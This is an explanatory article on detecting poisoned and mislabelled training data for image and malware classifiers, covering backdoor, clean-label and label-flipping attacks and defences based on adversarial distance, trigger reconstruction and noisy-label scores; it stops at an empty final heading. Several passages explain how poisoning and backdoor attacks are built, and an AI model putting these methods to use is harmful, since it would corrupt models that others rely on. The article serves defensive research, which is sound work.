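# Detecting Poisoned and Mislabelled Training Data with Adversarially Generated Examples

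## Poisoned data, mislabelled data and adversarial examples

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes. It learns from a training set of inputs, such as photographs, emails or program files, each paired with a label meant to give the right answer ("dog", "spam", "harmless"). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels, but it cannot distinguish right labels from wrong ones. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave deep networks completely random labels. The networks fitted them with zero training error and then failed on new data. Removing bad samples from a training set therefore requires some other way to find them.

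Most developers scrape at least some of their training data from the web, buy it, or pay crowd workers to label it, and each of these gives strangers some control over what the model learns. *SAGE* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a dataset such as LAION-400M by buying expired web domains that the dataset still pointed to. For LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images, that is about 40,000 images and their captions.

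Some methods for finding bad samples use examples designed to make a model make mistakes. The defender looks at how the model responds to these examples and uses the response to decide which training samples to remove.

### What can be wrong with a training sample

Annotators sometimes mislabel data by accident, for example by labelling a photograph of a dog as "cat". Developers mostly accept such errors because models tolerate a fair amount of random noise. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry point out in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* that this tolerance is the usual justification for training on untrusted data, and that the justification fails when someone designs the noise to do damage.

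Data poisoning is deliberately designed noise in training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. These attacks differ in what the attacker wants from the trained model and, separately, in which part of a sample the attacker can change.

An availability attack aims to lower the model's overall performance. Nelson and colleagues did this to spam filters by planting spam emails that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that the retrained filter began to block legitimate mail as well. These attacks tend to be easy to notice because the model's test scores drop.

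Targeted poisoning makes a model misclassify a few inputs that the attacker picks in advance. For example, the model might label one particular photograph of a dog "cat" but classify other images as before. Backdoor poisoning makes the model misclassify inputs to which the attacker adds a trigger. In the first such attack, Gu and colleagues (2017) stamped a small patch, the trigger, onto some training images and changed those images' labels to a class they chose. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so test scores look normal. The attacker has to act twice, first by altering the training data and later by adding the trigger to an input of the finished model.

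Availability attacks are also called "untargeted" or "indiscriminate" attacks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) classifies backdoors as a kind of targeted attack, while NIST treats the two as separate categories.

In label flipping, the attacker changes labels but leaves the inputs alone, as when a crowd worker deliberately marks a batch of dog photographs "cat". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the input, but the label still looks correct to a human. For example, an attacker might slightly retouch a photograph of a dog, still labelled "dog", to change how the model treats some other image. A person checking labels by eye would catch the flipped batch but miss the retouched photograph.

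NIST defines clean-label poisoning a little differently, as poisoning by an attacker who does not control the labels. In its malware example, attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, where antivirus tools label them. The two definitions usually cover the same attacks, but if an attacker fools the antivirus tools, the sample is clean-label under NIST's definition even though its label is wrong.

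*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels. It tests the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacker first trains models on a conventionally backdoored copy of the data, then searches for labels on the untouched images that would make a new model train in a similar way, and finally flips the labels where the search most strongly favours a wrong class. With 1,500 labels flipped, 3% of the set, the new model assigned 99.7% of source-class test images containing the trigger to the attacker's class, while its ordinary accuracy fell by about three points. Because none of the new model's training images contain the trigger, a search for tampered pixels would find nothing, and the wrong labels are the only evidence of the backdoor.

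### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples come from a different line of work, on attacks against models that have finished training. Szegedy and colleagues found that one could take an image a network classified correctly, change it so slightly that a person would see no difference, and get a wrong answer. Stated as an optimisation problem, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

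Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\delta$ the perturbation to the input. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output moves away from the label. The condition on the right caps the change to any pixel value at $\epsilon$. The search keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes the input to increase the loss, whereas training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce it.

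Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single step often suffices. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Their fast gradient sign method throws away the sizes and keeps the signs:

$$\delta=\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

Each pixel value changes by exactly $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, this would increase it the most of any change of at most $\epsilon$ per value, and the increase would be $\epsilon$ times the number of values times their average absolute slope.

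That product explains why an invisible change can raise the loss so much. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Suppose the average slope is only 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 8/255, eight steps on the usual brightness scale. Each value then adds only about 0.0003 to the loss, but together they add about 0.96. With the usual logarithmic loss, that cuts the probability given to the right label by more than half. Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because some of its changes raise the loss and others lower it, so they mostly cancel.

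A simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of them wrong after one such step. The step was large, a quarter of the pixel range, though people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, a stronger network misclassified 87% of the perturbed test images and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

In one common variant, the attacker pushes an image towards a chosen wrong class by computing the loss for that class and *subtracting* the signed gradient. In another, more effective variant, the attacker replaces the one big step with many small ones, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the result back inside the limit. Projected gradient descent, the standard method today, works this way. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that the one-step method is built for speed and does not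 look for the *smallest* change that works. To measure how close a sample is to the point where the prediction flips, a defender needs a more careful search.

An adversarial example computed on one model often also fools models with other architectures, or models trained on other subsets of the data. This matters for data cleaning because attackers and defenders can compute their examples on one model and expect them to be informative about another.

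### Probes that involve no optimisation

Strictly, an adversarial example is an input found by searching for one that makes a model err. People also use the term loosely for any input that causes a model to make a mistake. In a case described by NIST, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring, without computing gradients.

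Defenders work in both ways too, so a wider word is useful. A probe is any example that a defender builds or alters to test a model or a training sample, and an adversarial example is one kind. The main kinds of probe are these:

- A perturbed copy is a training sample with a small change of its own, which may be optimised or may be plain noise.
- A shared perturbation is a single pattern added to many inputs at once. The defender usually finds it by optimisation, in the hope that it will resemble an attacker's trigger.
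- A deliberately wrong label is one that the defender attaches to a sample before training on it, to see which other samples resist or go along. No search over inputs is involved.
- An altered caption is a swapped or rewritten text next to an unchanged image, again usually without any optimisation.
- An attack prompt is a text meant to draw an unsafe answer from a language model. Some people write them by hand and others search for them automatically.

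An optimised probe takes more computation than a plain alteration and depends on the particular model whose gradients produced it. However, a plain alteration can easily miss a weakness that lies in one unusual direction.

### The same object as tool and as poison

An adversarial example is a set of numbers that contains no record of who made it or why. Adding it to a training set with a label may make the resulting model more robust or severely damage it.

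The label only partly distinguishes poisoning from adversarial training, which is the benign use of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network equally on ordinary digits and perturbed ones, always with the correct label, and recomputed the perturbations as the network changed. Its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, also used perturbed images with their correct labels, but got the opposite result. Ideally, an availability attacker would choose the perturbations that maximise the clean-data loss of a model trained on the perturbed images. For a neural network, solving this two-level problem means differentiating through a whole training run, which is infeasible. Fowl and colleagues used ordinary adversarial examples instead. They trained one model on clean data,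 froze it, and perturbed every training image to raise that model's loss, using 250 steps and a limit of 8/255. They then trained new models from scratch on the perturbed images. A ResNet-18, a common image network, reached 94.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on clean images but 6.25% when trained on the perturbed ones, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Training on images with random noise within the same limit gave 90.52%.

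The new networks did worse than guessing on clean images because they had learnt to associate features with the wrong labels, even though they fitted their training data almost perfectly, at 99.99%. When Fowl and colleagues perturbed images of dogs towards "cat", the images picked up faint features that networks use to recognise cats but kept the label "dog", so the trained network classified clean cats as dogs. Giving each perturbed image the label that the frozen model assigned to it ("cat" for the perturbed dog) brought accuracy back up to 75.69%. These samples are therefore in a sense mislabelled, although their labels look correct to a person. A victim can't make the same repair, because it requires the frozen model, and training that model requires the clean data.

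The 6.25% figure comes from a training set in which *every* image is perturbed, a condition the paper's title leaves out. That condition is realistic for the use Fowl and colleagues had in mind, in which companies make their users' photographs useless to scrapers. When a tenth of the data was left clean, a model trained on the mixture reached 85.34%, slightly better than the 82.30% from the clean tenth alone. When half was clean, the figures were 92.20% and 92.48%. Diluted in this way, the poisoned images have little effect. Adversarial training also recovered much of the loss, reaching up to 83.01%, but it took a lot of computation. These results suggest that perturbed images with the same labels help in adversarial training but do harm as poison because adversarial training includes clean images and its perturbations keep changing with the model, while the poisoned set has a fixed false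 pattern and nothing to correct it.

An attacker with access to only a few samples needs a more specific plan, such as a backdoor. Turner and colleagues first restricted the patch attack of Gu and colleagues to images that already belonged to the target class, so that every label would look correct. The attack then rarely worked, because a network can recognise a patched airplane from the airplane itself and doesn't need to learn the patch. They therefore applied an adversarial perturbation, computed on a separate model, before adding the patch. The perturbation makes the airplane hard to recognise, so the network relies more on the patch. With 75 poisoned airplane images among 50,000, the attack worked more than 70% of the time with medium and large perturbations, and almost never without them. The largest perturbations visibly distorted the images. Stronger perturbations make the attack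 more effective but also make the images look less normal, which gives a detector a signal to use.

In malware detection, the defender's own tools may produce the wrong labels. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used automatic generators to modify real malicious Windows programs, for example by adding sections or padding, until a classifier labelled them benign. If a security firm collects such files and uses an existing classifier to label them for the next round of training, those it misclassifies enter the training set as "benign". Košťál and Jureček simulated this by setting the share of mislabelled files by hand, and trained 99 classifiers on each of two collections.

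On the first collection, the unpoisoned classifier missed 26.1% of the modified malware. When added samples, all mislabelled, made up 0.5% of its training data, it missed 92.8%. When all or 90% of the added samples were labelled correctly, the classifier generally got better at catching modified malware, as in adversarial training. When 20% or more were mislabelled, it got worse. The F1 score, a standard summary of accuracy, was 0.9960 on ordinary test files both before and after the poisoning, so it would not have revealed the problem. The size of the increase in missed malware warrants some caution, because the first collection is narrow and its baseline classifier did badly on files from the second. On the more varied second collection, the unpoisoned classifier already missed 72.9% of the modified malware, and it again missed more after heavy mislabelling.

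### Measuring detection, and what "before training" means

A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. In a small experiment, Turner and colleagues hid 100 poisoned images with mostly wrong labels in CIFAR-10, trained a classifier on 1,024 images they trusted, and ranked the whole training set by the probability this classifier gave to each image's label, lowest first. The first 300 images included just over 20 of the poisoned ones, so flagging those 300 gives a true positive rate a little above 20% and a false positive rate of about 0.6%. Even with such a low false positive rate, more than nine in ten of the flagged images were clean, because poisoned samples are rare. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* adds that the clean samples lost this way tend to be unusual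 ones, which a model may need.

Detection is a means to an end, and the end is a model without the attacker's rule in it. For a backdoor the usual measure is the attack success rate,

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf 1\big[f(T(x))=y_{\text{target}}\big],$$

where $T$ adds the trigger, $f$ is the trained model, and $D$ is a set of test inputs from outside the target class. In words: add the trigger to inputs that belong elsewhere, and count how many end up where the attacker wants them. Researchers report it next to accuracy on clean inputs, since deleting half of the training set might remove a backdoor and ruin the model along with it. Zero is not always the right baseline either. Dey and Islam trained models on entirely clean labels and still found that 6.1% of trigger-bearing dogs came out as cats, because networks confuse dogs with cats anyway. For trucks and deer the figure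 was 0.1%.

The classifier that Turner and colleagues trained on 1,024 images is a proxy model, which a defender trains or borrows to inspect the data and does not intend to deploy. The 1,024 images are a reserved clean set, a small collection that the defender has reason to trust. Some detection methods need such a set and others do not, which matters when all of the defender's data come from the same doubtful source.

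NIST describes data sanitisation as removing poisoned samples before training is performed. "Before training" nearly always means before the final model is trained, and the defender may well have trained several proxy models by then. Two of the early methods that NIST lists under data sanitisation involve plenty of training. One tests whether a model's accuracy falls when a sample is added, and the other takes a majority vote among models trained on subsets of the data.

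The choice of proxy can matter more than the test that the defender runs on it. Dey and Islam showed this with the label-only backdoor, using a check that counts how many of an image's nearest neighbours, judged by a network's internal features, carry a different label. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned sample looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For labels flipped from dog to cat, the check scored 0.546 on features from a model trained on the poisoned labels and 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image network that had never seen those labels. Features from the first model's architecture, trained on clean labels, gave 0.995. Once a proxy has fitted the bad labels, its features group the images according to those labels, which makes the poisoned images hard to detect with this check. DINOv2 avoids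 this problem and requires no training by the defender, but the defender must trust whoever assembled the images that DINOv2 learnt from.

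## How small a change flips a sample: finding wrong labels

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and the surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary. The adversarial distance of a sample is the size of the smallest change that moves it across a boundary and so changes the model's prediction. Suppose a training set contains a photograph of a dog with the label "cat", among thousands of correctly labelled dogs. A network that learns this label probably does so by forming a small "cat" region around the photograph. A slight change to the photograph should then change the prediction to "dog", while a typical dog photograph would need a much larger change before the network predicted another class.

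### Distance for a linear classifier and for a deep network

For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance has an exact formula. The classifier computes a score, $w\cdot x+b$, and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Adding a change $\delta$ to the input moves the score by $w\cdot\delta$, so a change that just reaches the boundary must satisfy $w\cdot\delta=-(w\cdot x+b)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w\cdot\delta|$ is at most $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$, and it equals that only when $\delta$ points along $w$. The shortest change that reaches the boundary therefore has length

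$$d(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|}.$$

A linear classifier with weights $w=(3,4)$ and bias $b=-5$ has $\|w\|=5$. The point $(1.2,\,0.6)$ has a score of $3.6+2.4-5=1$, so it lies 0.2 from the boundary. The shortest change that brings its score to zero is $(-0.12,\,-0.16)$, which moves it to $(1.08,\,0.44)$. The point $(3,2)$ has a score of 12 and lies 2.4 from the boundary, twelve times as far. These distances are Euclidean. If each coordinate can instead change by at most $\epsilon$, as in the fast gradient sign method, the score can change by up to $7\epsilon$, and the two points reach the boundary when $\epsilon$ is about 0.14 and 1.71, respectively.

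The formula doesn't use the label. Suppose someone mislabels $(3,2)$ as negative. A linear classifier trained on many correct samples can't bend its boundary around one point, so it still predicts the positive class, and the point still lies 2.4 from the boundary. A defender can put a minus sign before the distance whenever the prediction differs from the label. The sample then scores −2.4 and drops to the bottom of the ranking. A deep network can bend its boundary around the point and fit the wrong label. The sign is then positive, but the distance is probably small.

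Deep networks have curved boundaries and no such formula, so the defender has to estimate the distance by attacking the sample with increasing strength. *Adaptive perturbation adversarial training* (2021) writes the distance as the smallest $\epsilon$ for which a step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the gradient changes the predicted class, and notes that this value is not known in advance. A defender might try 1/255, then 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. If the prediction first changes at 4/255, the true distance is at most 4/255. It could be smaller, because a better search might have succeeded at 2/255, so a weak attack can make a fragile sample look robust.

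*Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019) scored every sample in four image datasets by adversarial distance, which it measured by searching for the smallest perturbation that changed the model's prediction. Stock and Cissé had earlier counted the gradient steps needed to change the prediction. Searching for the smallest perturbation is more accurate than counting steps, but takes 10 to 100 times as long on average.

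The distances also depend on when training stops. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the boundary moves closer to training and test images as training goes on, even late on, when accuracy barely changes. A fixed cut-off can therefore mean different things for two networks with the same accuracy, so it is safer to compare samples within one network.

### Attacking every training sample

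The patent application *Method and System for Identifying Mislabeled Data Samples Using Adversarial Attacks* (EP 4057193 A1, published by the European Patent Office in 2022) turns this into a procedure for cleaning data. The defender attacks the training data with perturbations of several sizes and records the smallest size that changes the model's prediction for each sample, if any does. Samples that flip under small perturbations become candidates for mislabelling. With the four strengths above, an image that flips at 1/255 would be a candidate, and one that flips only at 8/255 would probably not be.

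The application counts a sample as mislabelled if its label is wrong, or if it is distorted or confusing and resembles several classes. A blurred photograph that could show a dog or a cat therefore counts even if "dog" is correct. This broad definition makes the method look better than it would if only wrong labels counted, because ambiguous samples already lie near a boundary. The abstract criticises existing systems for low confidence and the need for manual work but gives no detection rates, so support for the idea has to come from other research.

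*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* also found that images the network misclassified lay much closer to the boundary than those it classified correctly. This is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence about wrong labels, because a network can misclassify an image whose label is right. Carlini and colleagues asked 400 people to pick the best or worst example from sets of nine images of one class. When people picked the worst handwritten digit, 25% of their choices came from the tenth of images with the smallest adversarial distances, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Many of the least robust images in CIFAR-10 and in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing photographs, were ambiguous or misleading, and several had the wrong label.

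Distance to the boundary may also be an incomplete measure of fragility. Nayak et al. (2022), in *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-Level Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue for combining it with how much the model relies on high-frequency features, the fine detail in an image that attacks often corrupt. Their combined score was more precise than either part alone at flagging new images that a model would probably misclassify. They did not test it on wrong training labels, but a detector of wrong labels could use the same combination.

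### Rare, memorised and backdoored samples

A good detector should leave rare but correct samples alone. Carlini and colleagues found a group of these in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by comparing several scores. One score came from differentially private training, which adds noise so that a model cannot memorise a handful of samples, and rare samples get low scores on it. They took the lowest quarter on that score and kept the images that ranked in the upper half on the other scores, which included adversarial distance. This picked out every 1 with serifs in the training set, so a rare style can be well away from the boundary if the network has seen enough of it.

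Networks classified ordinary 1s with very high confidence, but small perturbations changed their predicted class. A single cut-off for the whole dataset would therefore flag many correctly labelled 1s. Ranking each class separately would avoid some of these false positives.

Removing fragile samples can make a model less accurate, even when many of them look odd. Carlini and colleagues trained models on 5,000 images at a time, chosen by adversarial distance. On MNIST, the 5,000 least robust images gave nearly 99% accuracy, better than any more robust group. On CIFAR-10, the best group started at the 60th percentile of robustness and gave 77%. But with more than about 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, models trained on the less robust images were more accurate. A developer with plenty of data would therefore lose some of the most useful samples by deleting everything near a decision boundary.

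Adversarial distance looks most useful for finding wrong labels that the network has memorised. After training, the network may give such a label a probability close to 1, so its confidence doesn't reveal the error. Carlini and colleagues looked for images on which an ensemble of models was confident, but which ranked in the less robust half by adversarial distance and did badly under private training. In the "shirt" class of Fashion-MNIST, they found images that looked like dresses, shorts and T-shirts. About 10% of the 5,000 least robust images met this definition of a "memorised exception", which covers ambiguous images as well as wrong labels. Requiring high confidence as well as small distance therefore gives a much shorter list than using small distance alone.

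*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) defines "Adversarial Distance" as how much perturbation an image needs to change its prediction, relative to what is normal for predictions of similar confidence. An image that flips much more easily than its confidence suggests gets a low value. Computing the distance requires no true labels, and the attack it uses needs only the model's predictions.

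Unlike mislabelled samples, inputs with a backdoor trigger usually take a larger change to flip than clean inputs. In *MDTD*, Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023) measured how much random noise an input can take before a backdoored model changes its prediction. For each combination of five image datasets and six triggers, they averaged this over 200 clean inputs and 200 inputs with the trigger. In 29 of the 30 combinations, the inputs with the trigger were farther from the decision boundary on average. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.015 for clean inputs and 0.875 for inputs with a small white square. The exception was a nearly invisible trigger on traffic signs, where the average was 0.308 for clean inputs and 0.239 for inputs with the trigger.

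This is probably because the network relies on the trigger as a shortcut, so changes to the rest of the image matter little as long as the trigger stays intact. *Model X-ray* (2024) mapped the decision boundaries of models with seven kinds of backdoor and found that the regions belonging to clean samples shrank, while the surrounding regions belonging to the attacker's class grew. Clean samples therefore become easier to flip, which widens the gap between them and poisoned samples.

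A patched image of a dog labelled "airplane" is mislabelled, but on this evidence a filter that flags only *small* distances would probably keep it. Rajabi and colleagues flag both unusually small and unusually large distances. They estimate each input's distance with a gradient attack, or with HopSkipJump if they can see only the model's predictions. They flag the input if its distance differs from the mean $\mu$ of 500 trusted samples' distances by more than a chosen multiple of the standard deviation $\sigma$ of those distances.

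On CIFAR-10, the gradient versions of this detector scored between 0.91 and 0.94 for five of the six triggers. The score is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of clean inputs passed. A score of 0.91 could mean that the detector catches 91% of poisoned inputs and flags 9% of clean ones. In a training set of 50,000 with 500 poisoned samples, a detector with those rates would remove about 455 poisoned samples and 4,455 clean ones. On flower photographs with the white-square trigger, the gradient versions scored below 0.1, possibly because some of the clean flowers were white.

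All of these measurements were made on inputs to an already trained model. Training samples with the same trigger would probably behave similarly, but Rajabi and colleagues were not trying to clean training data. Poisoned samples can also lie close to the boundary. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) describes a backdoor attack that relabels a few samples in the sparse area between classes, where they shift the boundary most.

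### Wrong labels chosen to look right

Many methods for learning from noisy labels assume that a network learns the correct labels first, so that wrong ones have a higher loss early in training. In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) designed label flips that break this assumption without changing any images.

Zhang and colleagues start from correct labels and train a network for 120 epochs (passes over the data), keeping a table with an entry for each image and class. With the usual logarithmic loss, each epoch changes an entry by $\alpha\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives that class and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the network gives a photograph of a dog a 10% chance of being a cat and a 0.01% chance of being a ship, the "cat" entry falls by 0.23 and the "ship" entry by 0.92, before the method rescales the entries. After training, they select the images with the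 lowest entries and label each one with its lowest class, so this dog would be labelled "ship".

Human-like labelling errors gather near class boundaries, while these flips fall mostly on images far from any boundary, in clusters that share the same wrong label. The network can learn such a cluster as a separate pattern. In the experiments, it fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones, and the two groups' losses then became almost indistinguishable. The clusters are probably a problem for adversarial distance too, because a network that learns a whole region of consistent wrong labels no longer has to make a small exception for each sample, though Zhang and colleagues did not measure this.

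To separate the labels again, they attack the labels themselves. Write each label as a list $Y'$ with a 1 for the assigned class and 0 for the others. After a few epochs of ordinary training, the defender computes

$$\tilde Y=Y'+\lambda\,\nabla_{Y'}L\big(Y',f_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $X$ stands for the images and $\lambda$ is the step size. This adds the most weight to the classes that the network considers least likely. Before the step the wrong labels had the lower losses. Afterwards they had the higher ones, because they were more sensitive to the perturbation. The defender then fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses, keeps the labels in the low-loss group, and treats the remaining images as unlabelled. The paper's abstract describes this perturbation as happening at each epoch, but the algorithm applies it only once. Zhang and colleagues explain that in later training it is hard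 to control and can do serious harm if wrong labels slip into the trusted group.

The full method, Robust DivideMix, is named after DivideMix, an earlier method that splits labels by loss without the perturbation. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten epochs. ProMix and SOP are other methods for training with wrong labels.

| Training method | 40% random flips | 20% BadLabel | 40% BadLabel | 60% BadLabel |
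|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 64.79% | 75.31% | 55.72% | 35.66% |
| DivideMix | 94.74% | 82.13% | 57.65% | 16.21% |
| ProMix | 96.91% | 94.59% | 44.08% | 21.33% |
| SOP | 95.46% | 82.64% | 61.89% | 36.51% |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.71% | 91.76% | 85.96% | 73.29% |

At 40% BadLabel noise, DivideMix loses almost all of its advantage over standard training, while Robust DivideMix keeps most of it. The gain is smaller in other settings. ProMix loses little accuracy at 20%, and on CIFAR-100 an older method called RoG beats Robust DivideMix at both 20% and 40%. Robust DivideMix also does worse than DivideMix on some ordinary noise. With 80% random flips on CIFAR-10, it reaches 60.98% accuracy, compared with 81.58% for DivideMix. These figures also depend on how well each method trains on the images it treats as unlabelled, so they only indirectly measure how many wrong labels the perturbation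 finds. An attacker would need to control a fifth or more of the labels to match these experiments, so BadLabel is more useful as a stress test than as a picture of a typical attack.

### Detectors that use no attack

A defender can also look for wrong labels using outputs that ordinary training already produces. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared these detectors on image and tabular data with artificial and real label errors. They let each detector flag a share of the data equal to the true error rate and counted how many errors it missed. A defender would not normally know that rate, but they used it so that the comparison didn't depend on the choice of removal threshold.

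No detector won everywhere. The most reliable one averages the probabilities that the network gives each class over all training epochs. It then compares the assigned class $y$ with its strongest competitor:

$$S=\max_{k\neq y}\log\bar p_k-\log\bar p_y .$$

Suppose the network gives an image labelled "cat" an average probability of 0.2 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog". The image's score is $\log(0.7/0.2)$, or about 1.25, which is suspicious. If the averages were 0.9 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", the score would be about −2.89. Because the averages include the early epochs, the score can expose a wrong label that the network has memorised by the end of training. The score would presumably work less well on BadLabel, where the network fits the wrong labels first.

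*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) describes an earlier detector of this family. It deliberately mislabels some training samples by assigning them to an invented extra class, which the network can learn only by memorising those samples, and uses their scores to set the cut-off for flagging the other samples as suspicious.

In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) look at a network's internal features instead of its outputs, because the last layers are the most likely to overfit wrong labels. For a two-class problem, they reduce the features to a few dimensions and fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class in a way that resists outliers. They flag a sample if its features are sufficiently more likely under the other class than under its own. On several medical image datasets, their method found more of the wrong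 labels than Cleanlab, a popular tool, without losing precision. In one example, fine-tuning a network on the corrected labels reduced its test errors by 33.8%.

Attacks take considerably more computation than any of these scores. Each gradient step on an image takes about as much computation as training on that image once, so a 100-step attack on every image takes roughly as much as 100 epochs of training. A one-step attack at four strengths takes only as much as a few epochs, but it measures the distance less accurately.

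In a linear classifier, a sample's distance to the decision boundary is its score divided by $\|w\|$. Since $\|w\|$ is 5 for every point in the example, ranking samples by distance gives the same order as ranking them by score, so an attack adds no information beyond the score. In a deep network, the score changes at different rates around different samples, and an attack can find samples that the network classifies confidently but that are easy to flip.

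This seems to matter more on some datasets than on others. On ImageNet, a large and difficult image collection, Carlini and colleagues found that adversarial distance matched most closely with an ensemble's confidence and how much its models agreed. On the three smaller datasets, it matched very closely with a measurement that needs less computation, in which they fine-tuned the trained network on held-out data and recorded how far its output for each sample moved.

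The extra computation has therefore not been shown to be worthwhile for finding ordinary label errors. Carlini and colleagues compared how their scores ranked samples, but not how many known wrong labels each score found. Pickler and colleagues compared scores that come from ordinary training, and Chaudhry and colleagues compared their method with established detectors such as Cleanlab. An attack is easiest to justify when the defender has a finished model but no record of its training, because the averaged probabilities are then unavailable and the model can be confident in wrong labels it has memorised.

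## Reconstructing a backdoor trigger to find the samples that carry it

The perturbation used to measure a sample's adversarial distance usually changes the model's prediction only for that sample, but a backdoor trigger works on many. A backdoored model has learnt to associate the trigger with the attacker's class, so one small change can make it misclassify most images of another class as the attacker's. In a clean model, a single change usually has to be much larger to have the same effect. A defender who searches for a small perturbation that works on many images at once may therefore recover all or part of the trigger without knowing beforehand what it looks like.

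*Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) formally connects backdoor triggers to adversarial examples. Let $B(x)$ be the image $x$ with the trigger added. If the model classifies $x$ correctly and $B(x)$ wrongly, then $B(x)$ is an adversarial example with a perturbation of size $\|B(x)-x\|$. The attacker made this perturbation work by changing the model, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack looks for a weakness the model already has.

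### Searching every pair of classes

*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) uses this kind of search to clean a training set when the defender has no separate data known to be clean. It assumes that the attacker took images from one or more source classes, added a faint fixed pattern, and labelled them all with one target class.

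The defender first trains a proxy model on the suspicious data. In Dey and Islam's experiments, a proxy that had fitted the bad labels was nearly useless for checking an image's neighbours, but here the proxy must learn the backdoor, because otherwise there is no trigger to reconstruct. Xiang and colleagues turn off random cropping and flipping during this training so that the proxy learns the exact pattern rather than shifted copies.

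Write $m(x;v)$ for the image $x$ with the pattern $v$ added and any out-of-range pixel values clipped. For each source class $s$ and target class $t$, the defender looks for a small $v$ that solves

$$\max_v\;\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\mathbf 1\big[f(m(x;-v))\neq t\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\mathbf 1\big[f(m(x;v))=t\big]\ge\pi,$$

where $D_s$ and $D_t$ are the training images labelled $s$ and $t$. The condition on the right requires that *adding* the pattern move at least a fraction $\pi$ of the source images to the target class. The quantity on the left is the share of target-class images that leave the class when the defender *subtracts* the pattern. A poisoned image is a source image plus the trigger, so subtracting the trigger roughly restores the original, and the proxy should then give it the source class. A clean target image never contained the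 trigger, and subtracting something so faint rarely changes its prediction.

Counts like these have no useful gradient, so Xiang and colleagues replace them with logarithms of $p_t$, the probability that the proxy gives the target class:

$$J_{st}(v)=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\log\big(1-p_t(m(x;-v))\big)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\log p_t(m(x;v)).$$

They set $\lambda$ to 1, start from $v=0$ and take small steps that increase $J_{st}$ until the pattern moves 95% of the source images. Stopping then keeps the pattern small, so they don't have to choose a size limit in advance.

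Suppose the source class is "car" and the target class is "truck", with 20 training images labelled "car" and ten labelled "truck". The search stops once adding the pattern makes the proxy classify at least 19 of the 20 car images as trucks. The defender then subtracts the pattern from the ten images labelled "truck", and the proxy classifies three of them as cars, so the share that changed is 0.3. If $p_t$ fell to 0.02 for those three and stayed at 0.99 for the other seven, the first term of $J_{st}$ is about −3.23, compared with −4.61 if all ten had stayed at 0.99.

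If there is also good evidence of an attack, the defender deletes the three images and keeps the other seven. The defender could still make mistakes. If the attacker had poisoned three of the trucks but only two were among the deleted images, the true positive rate would be two in three, and the defender would have wrongly deleted one of the seven clean trucks.

### Deciding whether there was an attack

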